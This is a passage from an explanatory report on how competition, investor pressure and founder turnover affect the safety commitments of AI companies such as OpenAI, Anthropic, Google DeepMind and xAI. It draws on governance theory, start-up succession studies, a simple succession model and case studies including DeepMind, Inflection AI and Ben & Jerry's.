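# Leadership turnover and the safety commitments of AI companies: what happens to stated values when founders are replaced

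## What AI companies promised, and who can replace their leaders

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their founders described purposes larger than profit, and some also made safety commitments, which are public promises to limit, test or delay their own work for the sake of safety. The concern is that these commitments last only as long as the people who made them remain in charge. Building these systems costs billions of dollars, so each company must compete with the others for money, researchers and customers, and a chief executive who delays a product for safety gives rivals an advantage. The board or investors may then look for someone who will not delay. If this happens often enough, safety-minded leaders, meaning those who would accept a real commercial loss to keep a safety commitment, are replaced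 by leaders who would not, and the commitments lapse.

Only a leader's conduct can show whether they are safety-minded. A founder who often speaks about the dangers of AI may never have given up anything to keep a promise, and a hired successor may be stricter about safety than the founder.

### What the founders wrote

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its goal, according to its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015), was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". That wording appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a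 Kinder AI* (2015) and in the press release reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. On OpenAI's own website, the sentence now ends with "as possible", without "safely".

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter with more demanding terms. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Because it feared that a late race to AGI would leave no time for precautions, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values and concern for safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance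 that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI could lose its whole position in the market by keeping this commitment. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI itself would judge whether the moment had come.

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by seven people, several of whom had worked at OpenAI. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public benefit. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, announced xAI in July 2023. Its aim was to understand the true nature of the universe, a scientific goal that included no promise about safety. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had a similar kind of goal. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis summed it up in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything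 else."

### How the wording changed

Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organisation away from its stated purpose, usually towards profit. OpenAI left an unusually good record of its stated purpose because a US charity must describe its mission every year on a tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether the charity still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the entries for 2016 to 2024.

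At first OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the sentence about openness in 2018. In 2021 it changed its goal from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely", making its mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its tax return for 2024, it cut the statement to one sentence, which says that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This removed the mention of safety and the commitment to work free from the need for financial return, which had survived every earlier edit.

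Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, brought the deletion of "safely" to a wide audience. The texts she reproduces show six wordings, and therefore five changes rather than six. "Safely" entered only in 2022, although earlier versions did mention safe AI. She reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University who first noticed the change, thinks it signals that profit now ranks above safety. He also expects outsiders to find it hard to hold OpenAI's boards to a goal that neither the nonprofit nor the company names in its mission. OpenAI replied that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

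Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger than his reading of the motive. The sentence that OpenAI kept in 2024 is close to the opening of its 2018 charter, so the wording without safety was not new. OpenAI had used that short formula for six years, but in 2024 it left out the charter's next line, about building "safe and beneficial AGI". The loss of the financial clause is easier to connect to money. Late in 2024, as Gioino recounts, investors put in $6.6 billion on condition that the sum would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI had already explained in 2019, when it created its first for-profit arm with a cap on what investors could earn, that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Four years earlier, it had expected to spend very little of its first billion dollars.

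OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the company moved from commitments about its own behaviour to suggestions for the whole industry. *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* lists the promise to stop competing and the line about a duty to humanity among the omissions. Both are secondary accounts, and OpenAI still had the 2018 charter on its website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company regards the old promises as withdrawn.

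Anthropic's wording has changed much less. In a companion post, Willison (2026) quoted the company's certificates of incorporation, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 the company's stated benefit was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 has "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead, a change that, if it is drift at all, is not towards profit.

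A company's wording is limited evidence of why it changed its position. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, opens a discussion of OpenAI with a hypothetical friend, a vegan who lectures everyone about the harm done by meat and then one evening orders a steak, explaining that saving humanity may not require veganism after all. His explanation would sound the same whether he had honestly changed his mind or wanted the steak.

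### Who can dismiss a chief executive

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can dismiss them by majority vote. Founders usually start with most of the shares and so choose the directors themselves. Each time the company sells new shares to raise money, the founders' portion shrinks, and large investors often negotiate for a board seat.

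A company can slow this down by creating classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders own ten, with ten votes each, and outsiders own ninety, with one vote each. The founders then cast 100 of 190 votes, or 52.6%, while owning a tenth of the company. If the company sells another 30 one-vote shares, the founders cast 100 of 220 votes, or 45.5%, and lose their majority without selling any shares. A company that expects to raise money repeatedly can avoid this by giving one class a fixed percentage of the vote, however many other shares exist.

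Election timing also affects how quickly shareholders can replace a board. On a classified board, groups of directors face election in different years. With three equal groups, shareholders who want a new majority normally have to win two annual elections in a row.

Some AI companies don't follow this pattern. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors commonly choose their own successors, so investors had no vote over OpenAI's nonprofit board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, though the board took him back within days. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Alphabet's management decides who runs it. Being a founder of the laboratory gives Hassabis no vote in that decision.

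Directors must use these powers in keeping with their fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it serves. That mainly means the shareholders in an ordinary company, but in a charity it means the charitable purpose, and the difference mattered greatly in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's directors owed a special duty to the public as the charity's beneficiaries, and that giving up nonprofit control would violate it. This was one side's argument, and no court had endorsed it. The charter's line about a duty to humanity is looser still. Humanity cannot vote a director out or bring a lawsuit, so the promise depended on the directors' own conscience and on the state officials who supervise charities.

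### How founders lose control

The quickest way to replace a founder is for the board to dismiss them. This is mainly a risk for founders who lack a majority of the votes, since a founder who has one can usually replace the directors.

Investors can usually get what they want without a vote, by withholding further money or attaching conditions to it. This pressure immediately affects a company that spends more than it earns. Investors can also apply it without replacing the leader, as they did in 2024 when they made OpenAI's funding conditional on a different legal structure and left Altman in charge.

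When a company is sold, the buyer gets the votes and can appoint new managers. The February 2026 merger of xAI with Musk's rocket company SpaceX was unusual because Musk ran both companies and stayed in charge. Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* reports that eight co-founders left between January and March, most of them in the weeks after the merger. Musk explained the departures by saying that xAI "was not built right first time around".

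Founders also leave by choice, and leaders who dislike commercial pressure may go before anyone forces them out. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years at the company to start a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that outside a public company his team could make decisions that do not serve the purest financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Leaders also leave because of death or illness, which can happen without competitive pressure. Fidji Simo, who led product and business at OpenAI but was not a founder, stepped back in 2026 because of a chronic illness. In such cases the mission depends on who picks the successor.

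The least visible way to replace a leader is to reduce their influence while they keep their title. Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, gave up most management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive (Сизов, 2026, *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*, citing TechCrunch). By August 2026 the infrastructure and product teams reported to Brockman again. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on The Verge, describes him as running OpenAI day to day while Altman remains chief executive.

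One case can fit several routes at once. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over, reporting to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In his letter in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis presented this as his own decision, which would give him time "to focus on the big picture". But Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) describes difficult circumstances, with a flagship model months behind schedule, the loss of senior researchers to rivals, and resignations over a contract with the Pentagon. Nolan writes that the new title formalised a shift away from daily management. The change may have reflected Hassabis's wish for this job, Google's wish for a faster manager, or both.

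### Founders still in post

The founders' positions in late 2026 differ from company to company. OpenAI's 2015 statement named eleven people, including the two co-chairs. In August, Brockman said in Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits* that he and Altman had been constants through every change of team. A third founder, Wojciech Zaremba, now works for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. Heath (2026) interviewed him about the foundation's $25 billion programme on resilience to AI in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) describes what Anthropic's founders were doing when the company listed on the stock market. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) confirms Hassabis's new role. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation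 Team* refers to Musk's AI group as the Super Intelligence group of SpaceX.

| Company | Founders at the start | Founders with a confirmed post in 2026 | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | Sam Altman, chief executive; Greg Brockman, president; Wojciech Zaremba, at the OpenAI Foundation | August 2026; June 2026 for Zaremba | Mint; Heath |
| Anthropic | 7 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jack Clark, head of public benefit; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer; Sam McCandlish, preparation of larger models | 19 November 2026 | Expansión |
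| Google DeepMind | 3 | Demis Hassabis, chair, without daily management | 21 October 2026 | Exame |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 12 | Elon Musk | March 2026; November 2026 for the group's new name | Mint; The Information |

Anthropic's other co-founders are Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown and Chris Olah, and none of the seven is known to have left. At DeepMind, Shane Legg was still chief AGI scientist in 2025, while Mustafa Suleyman left Google in 2022.

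Whether a company replaces its leaders and whether it changes its commitments are separate questions, so the table should not be read as a ranking of how safe each company's promises are. Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI in 2015 and are there now, and every rewording of its mission happened in between. Nearly all of xAI's founders left, but the one who held the power stayed, so their departure reveals little about what a new leader would do with the company's aims. Google DeepMind changed its leader too recently for anyone to judge the effect on its commitments.

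The concern would be better supported if a company kept a costly commitment under its founder and dropped it under a successor, while a comparable rival kept both its founder and its commitment. If commitments weaken just as fast under founders, competition may be the cause, and rules that keep founders in place would protect those commitments much less than they seem to.

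## Why competition might replace safety-minded leaders

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that he believes the chief executive of every main AI company "wants to disarm". He said none can do so alone, because rivals would overtake the company and its investors would dismiss the chief executive (Fortune, 2026). Some chief executives had said this in public and others had told him privately, according to NDTV.

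Nobody else can check the private conversations, and a chief executive has a motive to say "I would stop, but they would fire me," because it is an excuse as well as a warning. Still, Russell is making a specific claim about how companies get their leaders.

### The argument step by step

Keeping a safety commitment takes money or time, so companies that skip a precaution gain on those that take it. Investors, researchers and customers move to the companies that are gaining. They also influence who runs a company, and they prefer leaders who will not give up gains for safety. After several changes of leader, the people in charge will on average care less about safety than the founders did.

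Some safety work is profitable. A company that stops its model from leaking customers' data, for example, will sell more. Public commitments matter for the work that companies have a financial reason to skip. OpenAI promised about a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future, more powerful systems. Computers used for that work are unavailable for training the next product. In Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that OpenAI could have kept such a promise for most of its history, but not once investment and competition had grown. The company never gave the team the resources it had promised, according to Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*.

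Skipping a precaution can save a company time, but the accident it would have prevented may do the company more harm than the time was worth. A law that bound every company would remove the advantage, and Russell's complaint is only that no company can disarm "unilaterally". Without such a law, the gain arrives within months, while the accident may never happen or may hurt people who have no dealings with the company. Investors also punish companies for being late. Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was losing the AI race, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of law and AI. Samsung had not slowed down for safety's sake, so the example shows how investors react to lateness in general.

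Investors respond to these gains more reliably than staff or customers do. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, expect one or two enormous successes to pay for many failures, so they have reason to favour risky strategies. Researchers and business customers sometimes prefer the more careful company, but AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which gives even a worried researcher a personal interest in growth. Investors valued OpenAI at $80 billion in a sale of employees' shares in February 2024, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier.

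A founder with a majority of the votes has the formal power to ignore what all these groups want, and OpenAI's nonprofit board had it too. But staff and suppliers, like investors, can pressure a company by threatening to withhold something it cannot do without.

Even if all this is true, successors won't necessarily care less about safety. Boards look for skill in selling, hiring and raising money, and people with those skills can also take danger seriously. Selection works against safety only if such people are rare, or if boards reject candidates who would accept a loss for the sake of safety. The second is more plausible. If a candidate says she might hold back a finished product for six months, a rival who never mentions delays looks more profitable, and directors could choose the rival without having anything against safety.

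Another difficulty with Russell's version is that if chief executives already hold back because they expect to lose their jobs, the threat is enough and no one has to be replaced. Commitments can then weaken under the same leaders. Lambert described something similar in 2024. He thought the leading laboratories were starting to behave like ordinary technology companies because they had to pay for the next generation of models, "not because the culture has changed". He argued that to raise around $100 billion, a company had to either look normal to traditional investors, for example by listing on the stock market, or join a company that already had the money. He thought OpenAI had chosen the first option and expected other laboratories to choose the second. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market too.

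### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of publicly traded companies to drop social commitments over time. Their explanation, set out in the Harvard chapter, works even if most shareholders have good intentions. It starts with a "clean" company, which gives up some profit to avoid doing harm. A bidder offers a high price for everyone's shares because he plans to run the company "dirty" and earn more. Each shareholder has to decide whether to sell.

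Suppose a shareholder would give up $2,000 to prevent the takeover, and would make $500 by selling. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. But she owns a tiny part of the company, and there may be only one chance in 10,000 that her shares decide the outcome. Refusing would lose her $500 for an expected benefit worth 20 cents to her, so she sells. If enough shareholders reason this way, the dirty bidder wins, even though most of them would rather have kept the company clean.

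Directors can foresee a takeover, so they adopt the dirty policy themselves to keep control. Hart and Zingales added that directors tend to believe their fiduciary duty requires them to maximise shareholder value, so a company can adopt that policy even without a bidder. Because leaders in this theory change policy to keep their positions, it more directly supports the fear that commitments will weaken than the fear that companies will replace the people who made them.

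Hart and Zingales also suggested defences. A founder could write the clean policy into the company's charter, keep shares with extra votes, or hand control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. All of these take power away from ordinary shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in different ways.

Roberto Tallarita, a professor of corporate law, was the first to apply the theory to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He wrote the article after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. The Harvard chapter builds on his article and concludes that the companies had defended themselves against the wrong people, because the danger came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also hold large stakes in the company's future profits.

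Ordinary employees and suppliers have little to gain from a risky strategy, because a company that fails cannot pay wages or bills. Ordinary shareholders gain from risk but can do little more than vote, sue or sell. Superstakeholders gain from risk and can also bring the company to a halt. OpenAI's researchers could find other work at once. Microsoft was both an investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computers, and Altman told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. In November 2023, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board that had fired Altman agreed to reinstate him.

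Formal safeguards can give directors the legal right to choose a company's leader, but they cannot oblige anyone to work for that leader or to sell the company computing power. Directors may therefore have to choose between keeping a leader they no longer trust and losing the company's staff.

The chapter presents its account of the board's miscalculation as speculation. OpenAI's employees may also have acted out of loyalty, or because they thought the directors had explained themselves badly. Employees can use the same leverage to protect a commitment, since researchers could threaten to leave when a company drops one. Carrying out that threat would be expensive because of their shares, but still possible.

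Young companies pay employees in shares because they have little cash, so any remedy has to include another way to pay. One option in the chapter is to give employees shares after about three years, with the number depending on whether the company has met its safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself become less committed to it could set easy targets. An outside referee modeled on Anthropic's trust would be more reliable. Some harms would also appear only after employees had received their shares.

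A company could also borrow on terms that penalize it for drifting from its mission. It could issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or take cheap loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would shrink every existing owner's stake. It could use the cash to pay people who would otherwise want shares. But few investors would lend on such terms, and AI companies need enormous sums. In 2024, OpenAI's investors set a debt condition that pushed the company in nearly the opposite direction.

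Tallarita doubted that any arrangement inside a company would be enough. Corporate innovations "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", he wrote in a passage quoted by Board Agenda (2023), and once AI had become uncontrollable it would be too late for a board to shut it down. Unlike a charter, public rules can also bind every company, so that a leader who obeys them loses nothing to rivals.

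The Harvard chapter covered private companies and treated the threat from traditional shareholders as almost nonexistent. Anthropic's listing brings in the scattered owners whom Hart and Zingales had in mind. The company's trust and its founders' votes must now withstand pressure from the stock market as well as from staff and suppliers.

### How often founders lose the top job

Too few AI companies have changed leaders for anyone to measure whether safety-minded leaders lose their jobs more often than others. Research on ordinary start-ups does show how often boards replace founders, and why.

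Noam Wasserman did the best-known work on how often founders are replaced. *The founder's dilemma* (2008, figures from the 2011 reprint) analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. In the fourth year 40% still held the post, and fewer than a quarter led their company's stock-market listing. Wasserman later built a database of more than 10,000 start-ups (Voyles, *The Hypergrowth Conundrum*, 2013). In a Stanford talk, *When Founders are Replaced* (2012), he said it took slightly longer, just over four years, for half of founders to be replaced. He also said that boards had initiated 73% of the changes, and that 52% of founders had lost the job by the third round of outside funding.

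Success makes a founder more likely to be replaced. In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Wasserman followed 202 internet companies and found that the chance of replacement rose sharply when a company finished developing its product, and again with each round of funding. Wasserman told Voyles that the founder was good at building the product, but the company now needs someone to run sales and other departments where the founder has never worked. By then, the investors who paid for the growth have seats on the board, and they judge the founder against the new job. A board that replaces a founder for this reason may have no view about safety, and could choose a successor who cares less about it without meaning to.

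Wasserman described founders as choosing between being "rich" and being "king". Those who give up shares and control tend to end up with a more valuable company. *The throne vs. the kingdom*, his later study of 6,130 American start-ups, found that companies were significantly less valuable when their founders still controlled the board or held the top job. He attributed this to the resources that founders obtain by giving up control, though a company that is already valuable can also attract investors who demand board seats. The founder of an AI laboratory has less of a choice, since training the largest models takes billions of dollars that only outsiders can provide.

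Going public does not usually restore a founder's control. In *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?*, Broughman and Fried (2020) examined a random sample of 652 American companies that first took venture capital between 1990 and 2012 and later went public. A founder was chief executive of 41% of them at the listing and of 21% three years later. Some of the companies had been sold or delisted by then, but about a quarter of the founders who were chief executive at the listing had left the post while their company was still public.

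Few founders had enough votes to protect them. Only about 7% of the companies had a founder as chief executive and a founding team with at least 30% of the votes, and three years later only 2.5% did. At the time of the first venture capital investment, a founder had a 0.4% chance of reaching that position and keeping it for three years. Only about 5% of the companies had shares with unequal votes when they listed, but about 15% of those first funded from 2005 onwards did. These averages are therefore a poor guide to AI founders who hold special voting shares.

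Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found much less turnover than Wasserman did. Of 11,929 companies founded between 1995 and 2008, 15% replaced at least one founder. Part of the gap is probably because Wasserman's percentages describe companies that had reached a certain age or funding round. Ewens and Marx counted replacements across a whole sample of venture-backed companies, many of which may have failed before any investor considered replacing the leader.

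Ewens and Marx's main finding gives investors a reason to replace founders. In a simple comparison, companies that replaced a founder did worse, but that could be because companies in trouble are more likely to make a change. To separate the two, Ewens and Marx used legal changes in 14 states that made non-compete agreements easier or harder to enforce. These agreements stop employees from joining a rival, so the changes affected how easily any company could hire an experienced manager. With this method, replacing a founder made a stock-market listing or a good sale more likely. The benefit seemed larger when the founder then left the company altogether. That could be worse for a safety commitment, because the person most likely to remind the successor of an old promise has gone.

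Investors also affect where the successor comes from. *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) reports that CEOs are more likely to be replaced as more prominent investors put money in, and that successors are disproportionately outsiders who have already run a start-up. These outsiders made none of the founders' promises, and boards hire them for their record in building companies. That may make them less willing to make sacrifices for a safety commitment, but none of these studies measured it.

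### A simple model of succession

A small model lets us compare two parts of the argument, a bias in who loses the job and a bias in who gets it next. Let q be the yearly chance that a safety-minded leader is replaced, r the yearly chance that any other leader is replaced, and s the chance that a successor is safety-minded.

In any year, a company with a safety-minded leader moves to the other kind with chance q(1 − s), because the leader has to go and the successor has to be different. A company with the other kind of leader moves back with chance rs. Let p be the share of time that the company spends under safety-minded leaders. In the long run the two movements balance, so p × q(1 − s) = (1 − p) × rs, which gives:

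p = rs / (rs + q(1 − s))

A value of 0.10 for r is reasonable. According to the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, 16% of the chief executives appointed between 2015 and 2022 in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American listed companies, left within two years, or about 8% a year. Among those who had succeeded a founder, the figure was 21%, or about 11% a year. Half of Wasserman's founders had lost the chief executive job after just over four years, which is about 15% a year. That rate covers founders of every outlook, so it is not evidence of a bias against safety, but it suggests that q = 0.15 is not extreme.

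The table gives the chance that a safety-minded leader is in charge later on, assuming that each company starts with a safety-minded founder and that r stays at 0.10.

| q | s | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 71% | 56% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 67% | 48% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 55% | 33% | 14% |

If safety-minded leaders are 1.5 times as likely as others to lose the job, their long-run share falls from 50% to 40%. If all leaders are equally likely to be removed but only one successor in five is safety-minded, the share falls to 20%. For removals alone to lower it that far, q, the yearly chance that a safety-minded leader is removed, would have to be 0.40, giving these leaders an average tenure of two and a half years. In these examples, who chooses the successor matters more than a moderate bias in removals.

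The difference takes time to show, because a successor's views matter only once there is a vacancy. After five years the two changes have done similar damage (71% and 67%). Very strong protection can make up for a poor choice of successors. If special voting shares cut q to 0.02, the long-run share would be 56% even with s at 0.2.

The model leaves out a good deal, and nobody has measured s for AI companies. It treats q and s as independent, but the people who can dismiss a leader usually choose the next one, so investors who gain power over a board may raise q and lower s together. It keeps the rates constant, though a price war or a new law would change them. It divides leaders into two fixed kinds, but a real leader may drop a commitment to keep the job, and companies have weakened pledges without changing leaders. It also follows a single company. A careful company might keep a safety-minded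 leader for decades but lose most of its market to others, and then its leader's views would matter little to the rest of the world.

### Forces in the other direction

A reputation for safety can help a company hire. Lazzaro reported in 2024 that experienced AI researchers were receiving pay packages of up to $10 million, and suggested that a company's position on safety was also starting to matter to them. Her main example was Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned over safety concerns, and within weeks was doing much the same job at Anthropic. People who left OpenAI over similar concerns had founded Anthropic. If enough scarce researchers think this way, a board has a commercial reason to appoint a safety-minded chief executive, which lowers q and raises s.

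The evidence for this is thin. Leike was a safety researcher, and safety researchers are a small part of the staff. Outsiders also see a company's reputation sooner than its conduct, so a company could keep attracting careful people for some time after becoming less careful. Lambert observed that Anthropic had repeatedly said it did not want to feed an arms race, yet by 2024 many people thought it had the strongest publicly available model. If a safety reputation draws talented people, it can speed up the race they were worried about.

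Safety can also help sell products. A bank or hospital that builds its services on an AI model will suffer if the model leaks records or gives false answers, so it may pay more for a supplier that tests thoroughly. Even a chief executive who cared only about profit would keep that testing. But customers care mainly about their own losses. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon protects people outside the contract, and a customer has little reason to wait six months for it.

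Founders are not always more careful than their successors. The Harvard chapter discusses whether OpenAI's founders were ever really committed to safe development, without reaching a simple answer. xAI's founding aim included no promise about safety, so a successor to Musk would have no such promise to abandon. Investors sometimes remove a founder who has become a liability, as when they forced Travis Kalanick out as Uber's chief executive in 2017 after a series of scandals. A board that worries about lawsuits or regulators may also prefer a more cautious successor.

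Successors may also be better managers. Quartz's *We finally have proof that visionary founders make the worst CEOs* describes research using a survey of more than 13,000 medium-sized and large companies in 32 countries. Companies run by their founders were 9.4% less productive on average and scored lower on management, and the scores typically rose after the founder was replaced. Productivity differs from safety, but safety commitments also depend on routine management. Someone has to run the tests on time, record the results and have the authority to stop a release. A hired manager who does this well could keep a modest promise more faithfully than a founder who believes in an ambitious one but never builds the department to carry it out.

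## What happened to stated values when companies were sold or changed leaders

Several companies have made public promises about their values and then been sold, changed chief executives or lost their founders. For four of them, enough time has passed to see the results. DeepMind and Inflection AI built AI systems. Ben & Jerry's makes ice cream and Etsy runs an online market for handmade goods, so their promises concerned smaller dangers, but keeping them still required the owners to give something up.

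### DeepMind: conditions attached to a sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million, according to 1843 magazine's *DeepMind and Google*, which drew on interviews with 25 people, including current and former employees and investors. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported at the time that the founders had sold on condition that Google create an ethics board. They also wanted Google to keep their technology out of military use. They could ask for this because Facebook apparently wanted the company too.

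1843 also described a confidential contract that would give control of any AGI DeepMind built to a governing panel that included the founders, instead of to Google's ordinary management. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, told The Guardian that he couldn't think of another case in which a large company had set up such a mechanism while buying a small one.

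DeepMind refused to say who sat on the ethics board or what it discussed. In January 2016 a reporter asked Hassabis whether he would publish anything about it, and he replied, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well" (The Guardian, *deep mind*, 2018). Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a committee concerned with the distant future should work well rather than quickly. But a secret safeguard is hard to rely on, because if Google had ignored the board, only insiders would have known, and most of them worked for Google.

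DeepMind's managers then tried to get more independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports, citing a Wall Street Journal story, that Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. A board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

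Alphabet had little reason to agree. It owned all the shares and paid for the research. DeepMind's 2019 accounts show a loss of £477 million and £1.1 billion of debt that Alphabet had forgiven. The founders could resign, but they could not take the technology with them. Their bargaining position had been strongest just before they signed the sale, when they had another possible buyer.

The military condition seems to have weakened as well. Google published principles in 2018 that ruled out AI for weapons, and it removed that restriction in 2025. The July 2026 commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* discussed the resignation of Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to stop Google from agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models. According to the commentary, the agreement allowed almost any use, including autonomous weapons, and Hassabis had made it a condition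 of the sale that Google would not do this kind of thing. Neither company has published the 2014 terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke them, or whether they had expired or covered only technology that DeepMind owned at the time.

The founders kept influence by staying, but they had no right of veto. Hassabis ran the laboratory for more than twelve years after the sale. He kept it working on scientific problems that brought in little money, and in 2021 DeepMind made its predictions of protein structures free for anyone to use. In 2023 Google merged its other main AI research group into DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of both, which gave him more power over Google's AI but also tied his laboratory more closely to Google's products. This influence depended on his job, which Alphabet could change, as it did in August 2026.

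DeepMind fits poorly with the worry about replacing founders, because its independence failed and its military restriction ended while Hassabis, a co-founder, was still in charge. A successor might have given up both sooner, but the owner's control was enough to end them without a change of leader.

### Inflection AI: the people left and the company stayed

Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, started Inflection as a public benefit corporation in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. Its main product was Pi, a chatbot meant to be a kind and supportive companion for ordinary people. In July 2023 Inflection joined other AI companies at the White House in promising security and transparency measures. Investors put in $1.3 billion that year, at a valuation of $4 billion.

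In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. It also agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Scooping Up Most of Staff* (2024). *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports that under the deal Microsoft bought none of Inflection's assets, but paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to offer its models, and that Inflection gave up its legal rights over the mass hiring.

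Inflection remained an independent public benefit corporation after most of its employees went to Microsoft. Its directors still had the same legal duty, but they no longer had the team that had been pursuing the company's public benefit. The company turned from consumers to business customers. Bloomberg Law's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) reported, citing a person familiar with the deal, that the investors, who had put in more than $1.5 billion, would get their money back.

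A legal duty on directors does little to protect a company's stated values when most of its researchers have decided to leave. They are free to resign, and a board that refuses the licence fee loses them anyway and ends up with less money. Most of Inflection's employees moved to Microsoft four months after OpenAI's had threatened to do the same. Regulators examined the Inflection deal for its effect on competition, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it counted as a merger and cleared it in September 2024. Nobody was responsible for checking whether Inflection's stated purpose had survived.

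Suleyman may have thought he could serve the same purpose better at Microsoft, which had far more users and computers. He went there to run its consumer AI products, so in one sense his values moved with him. But Inflection's public benefit charter did not bind Microsoft. Anyone who had trusted Inflection because of its legal form now had to trust Suleyman personally, and trust Microsoft to let him act on his views.

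### Ben & Jerry's: an independent board inside a larger company

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on social causes. In 2000 they sold it to Unilever, a consumer goods company, for $326 million, with an unusual protection in the merger agreement. Ben & Jerry's would keep an independent board responsible for "providing leadership for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity" (quoted in Magic Baltimore, *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*). The independent directors chose their own successors. Unilever owned the company, ran its finances and operations, and had representatives on the board.

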